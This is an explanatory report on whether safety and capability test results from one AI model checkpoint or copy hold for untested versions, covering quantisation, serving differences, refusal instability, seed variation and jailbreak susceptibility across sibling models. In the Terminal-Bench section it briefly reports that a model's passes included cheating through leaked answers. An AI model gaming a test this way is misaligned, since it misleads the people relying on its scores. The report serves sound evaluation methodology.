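# When test results from one AI model or checkpoint hold for untested copies and siblings

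## How one AI model comes to exist in many versions and copies

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or how often it helps with a request it should refuse. The evaluator usually tests one version of the model, on one server, over a few days. A developer then applies the result to next month's update, a hospital applies it to a compressed version on its own machines, and a regulator applies it to the thousands of copies that answer the public at the same time. How far the result holds for these versions and copies depends on how similar they are to the one tested, and sharing a model name is weak evidence of similarity.

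A unit is anything an evaluator could test separately, such as a saved version of a model, a separately trained model, a compressed version, or a single running copy. A claim's fleet is all the units the claim is about, both tested and untested. A sibling of the tested unit is another unit that shares some ancestry with it, such as its training recipe or its exact weights.

### From random numbers to released weights

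A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. K2-Horizon, a family of six such models from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, has a development history that is unusually easy to follow because its developers published nearly everything they made along the way. Their technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), lists 380 checkpoints, which are weights saved at one moment of training, and 23 compressed builds. Most developers publish only the final weights, or none. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on another fully open family, uses the term "model flow" for every stage, checkpoint, piece of data and dependency that goes into a model.

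The largest K2-Horizon model has about 375 billion weights, which start out random. In pretraining, an algorithm keeps adjusting them to improve the model's predictions on 15.1 trillion tokens of text. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in a training run (one training of a model from start to finish), chiefly the starting weights and the order of the data. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of small models in five sizes, with ten seeds for each size and 154 checkpoints from every run. Repeating a run gives different weights, even with the same seed, because graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order and the rounding differences build up.

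Developers partly choose where pretraining ends. For the large K2-Horizon model, they averaged the weights of the final few checkpoints instead of using only the last one. They then trained the result on 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material in four stages, during which they extended the length of text it can handle from 32,000 tokens to 512,000.

Post-training turns this text predictor into something that follows instructions and completes tasks, mainly through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on worked demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The K2-Horizon team used reinforcement learning to train five specialists from the same checkpoint: search, knowledge work,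 tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. It then merged their weights into one model, which took a few minutes, and finished with 330 billion tokens of fine-tuning.

These steps can change a model's test results a great deal. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, the 375-billion-weight model passed 37.8% of attempts before post-training, 46.1% after the merger and 70.2% on release. Part of the last increase reflects a better fit to the test's format. The test software rejects replies it cannot parse, and rejections fell from 3.26 per attempt in the merged model to 0.11 in the released one, after fine-tuning on examples in that format.

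Models in the same family can also be trained differently. Two of the six K2-Horizon models had no reinforcement learning, and the smallest had no supervised fine-tuning. Published scores for a single model can also come from different checkpoints. According to a note on the first page of the K2-Horizon report, some scores for the second- and third-smallest models come from later checkpoints, made to fix endless repetition. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, distinguish the checkpoints of their own open models more explicitly, publishing the one from each post-training stage under its own name. However, they store other intermediate checkpoints as branches in the final models' repositories, so the same repository name can refer to different weights.

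After a model is released, people can make derived versions of it by changing the finished weights. Quantisation, for example, stores the weights with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. The large K2-Horizon model takes up 706 gibibytes at 16 bits per weight. The developers' two compressed builds, which store most of the weights in 8 and 4 bits, take up 364 and 214 gibibytes respectively. Outsiders can also make versions without the original developer knowing. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 open model projects, reports that people run published weights in new environments, fine-tune them for a language or a trade, quantise them, and use them to train smaller models.

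### One name on many servers

Most users never hold a model's weights and instead send requests to an endpoint, an address where a provider serves the model with its own hardware, software and settings. Providers make different promises about what a model name refers to. Anthropic states that each model name from the Claude 4.6 generation onwards refers to one fixed snapshot, whose weights and configuration it does not update. For some earlier models, it also offers short names that point to the most recent dated snapshot, so the weights behind such a name can change. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant on May 28, 2026, without changing its name (OpenAI, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, a request for "gpt-5.6" goes to gpt-5.6-sol, one of three models in that family.

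Copies of a model with identical weights can still behave differently, depending on the machines, serving software and settings used to run them. Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* describes snapshots that are identical on every cloud platform, but on Amazon's and Google's platforms a customer can choose between endpoints that route requests anywhere in the world and endpoints tied to one region. The machines and serving software may differ between endpoints, and in 2025 faults in Anthropic's serving systems degraded some of Claude's answers with no change to the weights. In the Apertus models, a flag in the request turns on a thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. This mode raises the smaller model's results in mathematics by up to 20 points. Some providers offer it at a separate endpoint, which makes one set of weights look like two models.

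### The order of shared ancestry

Versions and copies that share a name can therefore be related to a tested copy in quite different ways. The table lists these relations from closest to most distant.

| Relation to the tested copy | What the two share | What can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Same running copy, asked again | Weights, machine, software, settings | Random draws; the other requests on the machine |
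| Same weights on another server | Weights | Hardware, serving software, settings |
| Derived version | The finished weights it started from | Precision of the weights, or later training by anyone |
| Other checkpoint of one run | The run up to the earlier checkpoint | All training after that point |
| Other run of one recipe | Data, design, method | Every individual weight |
| Other model of the family | Developer, name, some data and methods | Size, design, stages of training |

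Some real cases do not fit a single row. If a developer post-trains two models separately from one pretrained model, they share a pretraining run but not a post-training run, which puts them between the fourth and fifth relations. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) orders its comparisons similarly, starting with pairs that share a pretrained model, then reruns from the same seed, separate runs of one recipe, and finally models with different recipes.

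The table ranks models by how closely they are related, but closer relatives do not necessarily behave more alike. The merged and released checkpoints of the large K2-Horizon model score 24 points apart on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Two other models in the family, one with 32 billion weights and one with 36 billion and a different internal design, score within about four points of each other on every benchmark that *K2-Horizon* reports for both. Shared ancestry is a reason to expect similar behaviour, but the degree of similarity needs to be measured separately for each behaviour.

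### What a score is

The figure of 70.2% comes from 500 passes in 712 attempts, eight at each of 89 tasks. It is an estimate of the model's pass rate, based on a sample of the tasks that someone might set and a sample of the attempts that the model might make.

Attempts vary because at each step a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software draws one at random. A different token early on can change the rest of the answer. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likely tokens. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely one. The K2-Horizon team tested its large model at 1.0.

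The precision of the 70.2% figure depends on whether it describes only these 89 tasks or a wider class of command-line work. For these tasks alone, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is at most √(0.702 × 0.298 / 712), or 1.7 percentage points. For the wider class, it is larger, because eight attempts at one task give less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks. In the extreme case, where the model either always passes a task or always fails it, the repeats add no information, so the effective sample size is 89 and the standard error is 4.8 points.

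Scores also depend on the scoring rules and test conditions. When the team had another model read the 500 passes, it flagged 24 as cheating, mostly through leaked answers. Counting those as failures lowers the score to 66.9%. The 7-billion-weight K2-Horizon model scored 44.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in one part of the report and 39.1% in another, where the testers allowed it a quarter of the text length. The checkpoint may also differ between the two, so the cause of the gap is uncertain.

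### How often the same copy changes its answer

Safety tests are harder to interpret when a model refuses a harmful request once and complies the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how common this is. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests from two public collections to four open models with 7 to 12 billion weights. Each model received each request 20 times, with five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. A sampling seed fixes only the random draws made during answering, and the weights did not change. Another model then labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial help or compliance.

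The 20 answers to a request did not all get the same label on 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model, with an average of 24.9%. That average pools answers from different temperatures, but most services run at a single temperature. With only five answers to compare at each temperature, labels differed on 7.8% of requests at temperature 0 and on 19.4% at temperature 1.0. The pooled average also counts a move from refusal to partial help as a change. With only two labels, it falls to 17.8% if partial help counts as compliance, and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal.

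Some of the changes at temperature 0 are real differences between answers. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave the same text all five times for only 73.4% of requests, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 17.6%. These differences probably come from rounding when a server handles many requests together. Other changes come from the labelling, since the judging model labelled nine of the 154 requests to which Qwen gave five identical answers inconsistently.

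Larsen also measured how reliable a single answer was for one of the four models, Llama 3.1 8B. A single answer matched the majority label of the 20 answers 92.5% of the time. When temperature was fixed and single answers were compared with the majority of five, the match rate was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. Larsen acknowledges that it is still unknown whether much larger models' answers vary as often.

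An average refusal rate is still useful, because flips in opposite directions largely cancel. For a refusal rate near 80% over 876 requests, with one answer to each, the chance error from sampling is below 1.4 points. Statements about a particular request are less reliable. The instability was also concentrated in certain kinds of request. For Llama 3.1 8B, the 20 answers fell short of 80% agreement on 89% of the requests for copyrighted text, but on none of the requests about self-harm. The unit's response profile, which is its rate of the behaviour on each prompt, is a better record than a list of labels, but estimating it takes several answers per prompt.

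### Variation within one unit and between units

All of Larsen's flips happened within single models. Within-unit variance is how much one unit's results vary when someone asks it again or uses other prompts. Between-unit variance is how much the true rates of different units differ. Asking one unit more questions averages out the within-unit variance but does nothing about the between-unit variance.

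Suppose an evaluator gives one model 10,000 risky requests and it helps with 500 of them. The rate is 5%, with a standard error of 0.22 percentage points, so the model's true rate on requests of this kind very likely lies between 4.6% and 5.4%. But the evaluator can't tell from these answers whether the rates of nine siblings, trained in separate runs of the same recipe, would all fall within a tenth of a point of 5% or range from 1% to 15%.

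A little algebra shows how the two parts combine. Let s² be the variance of a single answer, N the number of questions, and τ the standard deviation of the units' true rates. If the tested unit was an ordinary member of the group and no special pick (the condition that statisticians call exchangeability), then the gap between its score and the true rate of an untested sibling has the variance

s²/N + 2τ².

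Only the first term shrinks as N grows. When τ is 3 points, the gap has a standard deviation of 4.25 points with 10,000 questions and 4.24 with a million. Estimating τ requires testing at least two units.

Chang and colleagues studied 150 models of about a billion weights each, trained from 25 recipes. They collected 20 answers from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in wording meant to get round a refusal. These roughly 64,000 answers per model reduced the chance error from sampling answers to about 0.2 points. But one model's rate of non-refusal had a standard error of 3.44 points as an estimate of its recipe's average. Averaging three models from separate pretraining runs reduced that error to 1.99 points, almost exactly 3.44 divided by the square root of three, as expected when nearly all of the error comes from differences between models. The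 exact sizes of these errors are specific to small models and to the automatic judge used, which missed many refusals.

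## Stating the claim and deciding which units are interchangeable

The variance formula for an untested sibling holds only if the tested unit was an ordinary member of some group, so an evaluator has to decide which group the claim is about before choosing what to test. The easiest way to decide is to write the claim as a sentence that a later test could contradict.

### What a claim has to name

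A statement of the claim names the fleet of copies it covers, the property, the tolerance and the event that reopens the claim. For example: "From January to June, each copy of this model that our two providers serve with our system prompt will help with fewer than 2% of the risky requests in our test set. The claim reopens if either provider changes the weights, the serving software or the default settings." A rule defines which copies belong to the fleet, because providers start and stop copies all day and nobody could list them. The property includes the prompts and the scoring rule.

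*Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* (2026), a study of more efficient ways to run fairness benchmarks, sets no universal equivalence margin (the largest difference that the parties agree in advance to ignore) because the acceptable change depends on the application. The evaluator should still fix a number before seeing results. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, gives an invented example of a law firm that will accept defects in at most 3% of AI-drafted memos after a lawyer's review, and checks 200 memos of each kind. One defect in 200 supports the claim that a kind of memo meets this limit, because the 95% upper bound on the true rate is 2.35%. Two defects leave the claim unresolved, with an upper bound of 3.11%, and 18 refute it, with a lower bound of 5.90%. The claim is also unresolved for a later build of the same product, because the firm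 has no observations of it.

The reopening event matters because a product can keep its name after the system behind it changes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists "model version generalizability" among the threats to a trial's conclusions and gives the example that results from GPT-4 may not apply to GPT-4o. Reynolds recommends writing down an "update trigger", such as a new model, a changed prompt or a harmful incident. After an update, evaluators can usually keep the test questions and scoring rules, but they need new evidence for claims about the model's outputs.

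### Four claims that need different evidence

Suppose a fleet has 200 copies of a model, and a faulty installation left two of them without their safety instructions. Those two help with 50% of risky requests, and the other 198 help with 1%. The fleet's average rate is 1.49%, so a claim that the average is below 2% is true. A claim that at most 2% of copies exceed a rate of 5% is also true. A claim that no copy exceeds 5% is false, but an evaluator who tests one copy at random will miss the problem 99 times in 100.

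A claim about the fleet's average needs results from a fair sample of units, and it must state what the average is taken over. If the two faulty copies handle a fifth of the traffic, the average over requests is 10.8%.

To support a claim about the response profile, the evaluator must give the same prompts to at least two units and compare their results prompt by prompt, because averages can hide large differences. Reynolds cites a dataset in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions and compared scores before and after. In the median comparison, the average score moved by 0.68 percentage points, while scores on individual questions moved by 6.78 points on average, up or down.

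To support a claim about the share of units above a threshold, the evaluator has to test many units, each well enough to tell which side of the threshold it is on.

"No unit does this" is the hardest claim to support, because a single confirmed counterexample refutes it and clean results only limit how common the behaviour can be. Kaur (2026) calculates those limits in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. A unit that misbehaves on 1% of prompts has less than a 5% chance of completing 299 independent prompts without a failure. If a unit misbehaves once in 100,000 prompts, detecting a failure with the same confidence takes about 300,000 prompts, and the result applies only to the unit tested.

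Better methods of provoking the behaviour can help more than extra prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failure of that attack is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean answers on a benchmark where unsafe models misbehave once in 1,000 prompts and acceptable ones once in 2,000. Kaur also notes that a harm rate depends on the model, the attack method, the scoring rule and the sampling. Tests can therefore support the claim that "no unit did this under these attacks". A claim that isn't limited to those attacks needs another kind of argument, for example that no copy has access to the tool the behaviour requires.

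### When units are exchangeable

Units are exchangeable for a property if swapping their labels would not change what the evaluator expects of them before testing. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed the idea in *La prévision* (1937) to explain how past observations can bear on future ones. If x₁, …, xₙ are the units' rates, exchangeability means that

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(xπ(1), …, xπ(n))

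for every reordering π. In other words, the labels carry no information. Lindley and Novick (1981), in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, treat this as the link that lets a statistician pass from a sample to a new individual.

A theorem of de Finetti's, used in *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (Lin, Frei and de la Peña, 2026), links the tested units to the untested ones. If a sequence of units could continue indefinitely and stay exchangeable, the units behave like independent draws from one unknown distribution. Testing some of them gives information about that distribution, and so about the rest. A real fleet is finite, but the evaluator can treat it as part of such a sequence if the provider could keep starting copies in the same way.

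Lin and colleagues use the theorem to divide the uncertainty in an average over benchmark questions into uncertainty about which questions were sampled and uncertainty about the questions' common distribution. The same mathematics applies to units. When an evaluator estimates one fleet's average from a random subset of its units, the uncertainty about the common distribution cancels because the subset and the fleet share it, but it remains when the evaluator predicts the average of the developer's next fleet.

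Exchangeable units may differ widely. *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, says that Oscar Kempthorne confused "exchangeable" with "identical" when he objected in 1972 to calling schools exchangeable because they differ a great deal. Ten runs of one training recipe with seeds 1 to 10 are exchangeable before testing because nobody expects seed 7 to give a safer model than seed 3, even though their true rates may be far apart.

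Exchangeability depends on what the evaluator knows, so new information can end it. If the training log shows that run 7 crashed and restarted from damaged data, the evaluator can no longer treat run 7 as interchangeable with the other runs. The usual response is to sort units into groups and assume exchangeability only within each group. Bernardo (1996), in *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications*, gives the example of a drug trial with several doses and with men and women from different ethnic groups. The patients as a whole are not exchangeable, but those who share a dose, sex and ethnic group often are. For AI models, the groups might be copies with the same weights, precision and serving software. The groups' averages may also be exchangeable, in which case results from one group help estimate the others.

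Which models are interchangeable can depend on the property being measured. Among the 150 small models that Chang and colleagues tested, the pretraining data recipe explained about half of the variance in how often models failed to refuse, but had little influence on which prompts they failed on. An evaluator who pools models from different recipes is therefore much more likely to be wrong about how often an untested model fails than about which prompts it fails on. Likewise, a copy with web search and a copy without it may be interchangeable when testing arithmetic but not when testing whether they leak private data.

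### Equal failure rates, different failures

A developer tests two sibling models, A and B, on the same 1,000 prompts, and each fails on 100. Both failure rates are 10%, so either model can stand in for the other in a claim about the average. The developer then installs a filter on both models that blocks exactly the 100 prompts A failed on.

If the two sets of failures are unrelated, each prompt that breaks A has a 10% chance of also breaking B. A and B then share about 100 × 0.1 = 10 failures, give or take three, so the filter leaves B with about 90. Retesting A with the filter would find no failures. Adding a third unrelated sibling's failures to the filter would still leave B with about 81, and even a filter built from the failures of ten such siblings would leave about 35.

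The filter works better if the two siblings' failures are positively correlated. With a correlation of r, they are expected to share 10 + 90r failed prompts. At r = 0.5 they share 55 and the filter leaves 45, and at r = 1 it leaves none. The developer can't calculate r from the two average rates, so they have to run both siblings on the same prompts to find it.

### The best of ten checkpoints

Developers seldom release a checkpoint picked at random. Suppose a developer has ten checkpoints that all have a true score of 70, and measures each with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point. Before the test, the ten are exchangeable. The developer keeps the one with the highest score. The largest of ten such errors averages 1.54 points, so the chosen checkpoint will score about 71.5 on average in this test, but will average 70 on fresh prompts.

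This overstatement is called the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, put it at 1.03 times the error for four equal candidates and 1.77 times for sixteen. They warn that a common approximation for K candidates, √(2 ln K), is accurate only when K is large. For ten checkpoints, the approximation gives 2.1 points instead of 1.5.

If the checkpoints really differ, selection also makes the winner's score a worse estimate for its siblings than for the winner itself. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the same as the measurement error. The winner's measured lead over the group average is then about 1.54 × √2 = 2.2 points, of which half is real and half is luck. Its score is therefore 1.1 points too high for the winner and 2.2 points too high for a typical sibling. The same arithmetic applies when a developer releases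 the checkpoint that looked safest and quotes its result for the others.

These figures assume that the errors are independent. When all the checkpoints answer the same prompts, an unusually easy set raises every score. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) points out that this kind of shared error gives no candidate an advantage. Only the unshared error inflates the winner's lead. If half of the error variance in the equal-score example is shared, the inflation falls from 1.5 points to 1.1.

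The same kind of luck can affect published rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) calculates the effect for Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous models' answers. If a developer privately entered 50 identical checkpoints, each rated with a typical error of 6.34 points, the highest rating would be about 17.7 points too high. That figure uses the approximation √(2 ln K), where K is the number of checkpoints, and the exact expectation is about 14 points. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the inflation of the top score on 14 benchmarks by repeatedly drawing smaller sets of tasks and ranking the systems again. The inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and was 0.9 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. Seven of the 13 increases in that benchmark's top score during 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points.

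A developer can remove the bias by scoring the chosen checkpoint again on prompts that were not used to choose it. Hu and Tang tested this on systems that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept the changes that scored best. When the systems reused the same 16 questions in every round, the final score exceeded accuracy on unseen questions by 13 to 20 points. Scoring on 64 fresh questions removed the bias on average, but individual estimates of the gain were still off by about 6 points.

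Retesting the winner on fresh prompts corrects its score but does not make it typical of its siblings. For that, the evaluator has to choose units at random. *Excess Separability* (2026), which deals with test questions, describes randomisation as the only way to make them exactly exchangeable. It also gives a check for cases without randomisation. Applied to units, it requires that someone who sees only their descriptions do no better than chance at guessing which ones the evaluator tested.

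### Carrying a result from one unit to the next

Test results from 16-bit copies of a model might support the general statement "copies of this model refuse weapons requests", but they also fit the narrower statement "copies of this model refuse weapons requests when stored at 16 bits". Both statements cover every copy tested so far, but only the first covers a 4-bit copy, which might not refuse. Testing 16-bit copies on ten thousand more prompts would not help to choose between the two statements.

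This is a version of a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in the 1950s. If every emerald examined before some time t is green, that evidence fits two hypotheses equally well. One is that all emeralds are green. The other is that all emeralds are "grue", a made-up word for things that are either green and examined before t, or blue and first examined afterwards. The two hypotheses predict different colors for emeralds first examined after t.

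Reynolds takes the term "projectibility" from Goodman. An inference from observed cases to particular unobserved ones is projectible if it is justified for a stated use. The term applies only to individual inferences, so it makes no sense to call a benchmark or a model projectible in general. An inference can be justified by sampling the target cases directly, deliberately varying a suspect feature such as precision, repeating the test on a new system or in a new period, or using background knowledge of which differences matter.

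An argument about copies usually takes several such steps, and Reynolds's main point is that each step can be warranted without the whole chain being warranted. Suppose a developer shows that its 8-bit build refuses plain harmful requests at a rate within one point of the original's. A cloud provider then shows that its endpoint matches the developer's 8-bit build within one point on jailbreak prompts. Both may be right, but nobody has compared the original with the 8-bit build on jailbreaks, so the two studies together do not show that the endpoint matches the original. Reynolds's procedure for finding such gaps is to compare five fields wherever an argument combines two studies: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period.

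Matching fields are not always enough. Margins add up, so five links that each allow a difference of one point allow five points between the ends. Averages can also mislead. In another of Reynolds's examples, one study relates systems' benchmark scores (B) to defects in their draft memos (D), and a second finds that lawyers catch 90% of draft defects, averaged over the same systems. Predicting the final outcome (Z) takes

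P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B),

summed over the possible draft outcomes d. The second study supplies only P(Z | D), which is enough if, once the draft outcome is known, the benchmark score says nothing more about how the review will go. Suppose high-scoring systems mostly leave out a relevant case, which reviewers rarely notice, while low-scoring ones invent citations, which reviewers easily catch. The 90% figure is then too optimistic for exactly the systems that look best.

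### An older way to declare the population

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, is a method from educational testing for determining how far a score extends. The tester first declares a "universe of admissible observations", meaning all the conditions under which they would have accepted a score as equally good. The features that vary across this universe, such as raters or tasks, are its facets. A facet is random if the conditions tested stand for a larger set, and fixed if the conclusion covers only those conditions. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), for instance, raters and tasks are random, and the two types of writing task are fixed. The tester then estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each facet, as covered under "Estimating how untested units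 will behave".

Declaring the universe exposes limits that a report might otherwise leave unstated. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), on automated essay scoring, declares a universe of scoring models that share their training data and one fixed seed but differ in two parts of their design. Its results therefore apply to a developer's choice among those designs but not to other seeds, although seeds and model versions could be added as further facets. The object of measurement is a student's writing in these essay-scoring studies and the AI system itself in *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026). The latter uses three runs because a single run cannot separate chance variation from the way a particular system, question and judge combine. In a claim about a fleet, units are one more facet, and an evaluator who wants the claim to cover untested copies has to treat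 that facet as random and sample units accordingly.

Projectibility might seem to add nothing to these tools. The psychometrician Michael Kane's account of validity, which Reynolds builds on, requires the whole argument from a test score to its use to be coherent and complete, including the steps that connect one study to another. Validity theorists of AI have also worked on transfer. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) discusses a rebuilding of the ImageNet image-recognition test from new pictures, on which models scored about 11% to 14% lower but kept the same ranking. We can say without new vocabulary that the original results carried over to the new pictures for claims about which model is better, but not for claims about accuracy.

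Reynolds concedes the theoretical point but defends the procedure on practical grounds. Kane's rule that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link applies only if there is a chain, Reynolds argues, and AI evidence often comes from separate organisations that never agreed on what they were testing. Generalizability theory can show how far a score extends within one study's declared universe, but two studies may have declared different universes. This defence is reasonable for copies of a model, where the developer, provider and customer each see only part of the path. But it makes the contribution a checklist, and nobody has yet shown that evaluators who use it make better decisions. The law-firm results are constructed, and Reynolds calls for a prospective study. Reynolds also acknowledges that an evaluator can narrow a failed claim until it passes, which is a good reason to record what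 the fleet includes before testing.

### The record to keep for each unit

These comparisons are possible only if the evaluator recorded what the tested unit was. The most useful entry is a hash of the weights, a short string computed from the weight files that will almost certainly change if even one bit of them changes. The other entries cover what can change while the weights stay the same.

| Entry | What to write down |
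|---|---|
| Weights | Hash of every weight file, checkpoint name, numerical precision, parent model |
| Template | Exact system prompt, and the format that wraps each message before the model receives it |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, sampling seed, length limit, thinking mode |
| Software and hardware | Serving program and version, type of processor, number of requests handled together |
| Tools | Search, code execution and other tools, their permissions, any filters on input or output |
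| Date and place | Endpoint, region, start and end of testing |
| Results | Every prompt, answer and score, with the version of the scoring rule or judging model |

Batch size, the number of requests handled together, is easy to forget because it seems to affect only speed. *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* fixes batch size at one and precision at 16 bits in its reference condition, so that later changes can be compared with a stable baseline. Saving the individual answers matters because an average alone cannot support a later claim about response profiles.

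Customers of a hosted model usually cannot compute a hash or see the serving software. They should enter "unknown" in those fields, and any claim about another copy then relies on the provider's assurance that nothing relevant has changed. A promise to keep the weights fixed covers only the first row of the table.

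## Models trained separately from the same recipe

Two models from separate training runs never have the same weights, so an evaluator who applies one model's results to the other assumes that the recipe determines their behaviour. Developers make this assumption when they retrain a model after finding a fault in it, or when they judge a new training dataset by the one model they trained on it. The assumption is more reliable for some behaviours than for others. Sibling models get almost the same scores on ordinary benchmarks, but they can differ by several points in how often they refuse harmful requests, and they often fail on different requests.

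### What a recipe leaves open

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022), by Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, gave this problem its usual name, underspecification. A recipe is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the developer's own test but behave differently elsewhere. According to Chang and colleagues, D'Amour's team found that models differing only in their seed reached nearly the same accuracy but disagreed on individual predictions and on measures of bias.

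Studying this takes repeated training runs, which few developers publish. MultiBERTs, a forerunner of PolyPythias that Thibault Sellam and colleagues released in 2022, contains 25 versions of BERT, each trained from a different seed. BERT is an older Google model that analyses text instead of writing it. Chang and colleagues review research on such collections, which found that changing the pretraining seed affected a model's answers on a task less than changing the fine-tuning seed, but still shifted measures of bias. BERT models do not chat or refuse requests, so they offer little guidance on safety training.

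### Average scores barely move

For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten models with Meta's Llama 2 7B architecture on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the seed for the starting weights. After training, their scores had a standard deviation of 0.12 percentage points on HellaSwag, which has about 10,000 questions, and 0.87 points on the 1,165 science questions of ARC-Challenge. The spread was widest on the shortest tests, at 1.75 points on the 164 programming problems of HumanEval and 2.04 points on the 100 questions of COPA.

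Madaan and colleagues conclude that the spread between seeds is generally well below the uncertainty in a single model's score. But they compare one standard deviation between seeds with a 95% margin of error, which is 1.96 standard errors, and this makes the spread look smaller than it is. When compared with one standard error, the spread between seeds (averaged over checkpoints from all of training) is larger on five of the 14 tests. On Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the spread is 0.87 points and the standard error is 0.55. Chance differences that were independent from question to question would not produce a gap that large, so the runs probably differ there in some way that affects many answers together. In that case, a margin of error based only on the number of questions is too narrow for a claim about the recipe.

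The 50 PolyPythias runs, which range from 14 million to 410 million weights, also gave consistent average scores. Van der Wal and colleagues counted a run as an outlier if its final accuracy on any of four tasks was more than two standard deviations from the average for its size. Only two runs were outliers, both with 410 million weights, and they were also the only runs with loss spikes (sudden jumps in the error that training is meant to reduce). A developer can see a spike in the training log, so such a run is not exchangeable with its siblings.

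Models trained from the same recipe can also have similar average scores but differ more on a single task. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether models benefit from a first phase of training on artificial sequences of brackets. Three seeds of one set-up had averages of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 over many tasks, while their scores on a grammar test differed by up to 1.6 points. The first phase raised the average score by 1.7 to 1.9 points with every seed, but its effect on grammar ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, so a researcher with only one run could have reported either a loss or a gain.

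### Agreement on individual answers

Individual answers vary much more than these averages. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers of different seeds to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of questions on which two models agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Agreement between seeds rose to about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. If a question has four options and the models choose each equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means that they give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions.

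Seeds may agree more as models grow. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that PolyPythias models assign to the next token, using five seeds at each size. They measured the difference between two models' probabilities, p and q, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) log [p(s) / q(s)],

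summed over all possible next tokens s. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

The average divergence went through four phases. For about the first 16 steps of training, all the models gave every token nearly the same probability. Until about step 256 they became more alike, as their predictions came to match how common each word is. They then drew apart until about step 2,000, as each began to use context in its own way, and after that they slowly came together again. In this last phase, larger models came together faster, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. Every model's predictions improved throughout, so models can become less alike as they improve.

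This is some evidence that differences between runs shrink with scale, but the largest models tested had 410 million weights, about a thousandth of the large K2-Horizon model. The models converged on common words and on function words such as "the", but on rare words they ended further apart than they had started. The five seeds include one of the two outliers among the 410-million-weight runs, which may make the convergence at that size look weaker than it is.

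A program can detect the differences that remain. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained three models of a billion weights each that differed only in their seed. They trained a classifier on up to a million texts from each model to guess which one had written a new passage. It was right 46% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On six models from different developers, the same kind of classifier was right 85% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. The three models that differed only in seed could be told apart mostly by how often they used particular words.

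### Which jailbreaks get past each model

Unlike the models above, the 150 small models that Chang and colleagues tested had some training in refusing harmful requests. For each of 25 data recipes (particular selections of pretraining text), the researchers took three published models from separate pretraining runs. They made two versions of each by applying the same safety training with the examples in a different order. Each recipe therefore has six models, two from each pretraining run.

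A model's response profile here is how often it did not refuse each jailbreak prompt. The researchers compared the models' profiles using their correlation, r, which is 1 if one model's rates rise and fall exactly in line with the other's and 0 if there is no such relation.

Chance lowers this correlation. With 20 answers per prompt, a rate whose true value is 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so even two identical models would get somewhat different profiles. Chang and colleagues therefore apply a correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. It treats each measured rate as the true rate plus independent noise. On average, the noise doesn't change how two profiles vary together, but it inflates the variance of each one. Let ρ be a model's reliability, meaning the share of the variance in its measured profile that is real. The measured correlation between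 models a and b is then the true correlation multiplied by √(ρa ρb), so dividing by that factor removes the effect of the noise:

corrected r = r / √(ρa ρb).

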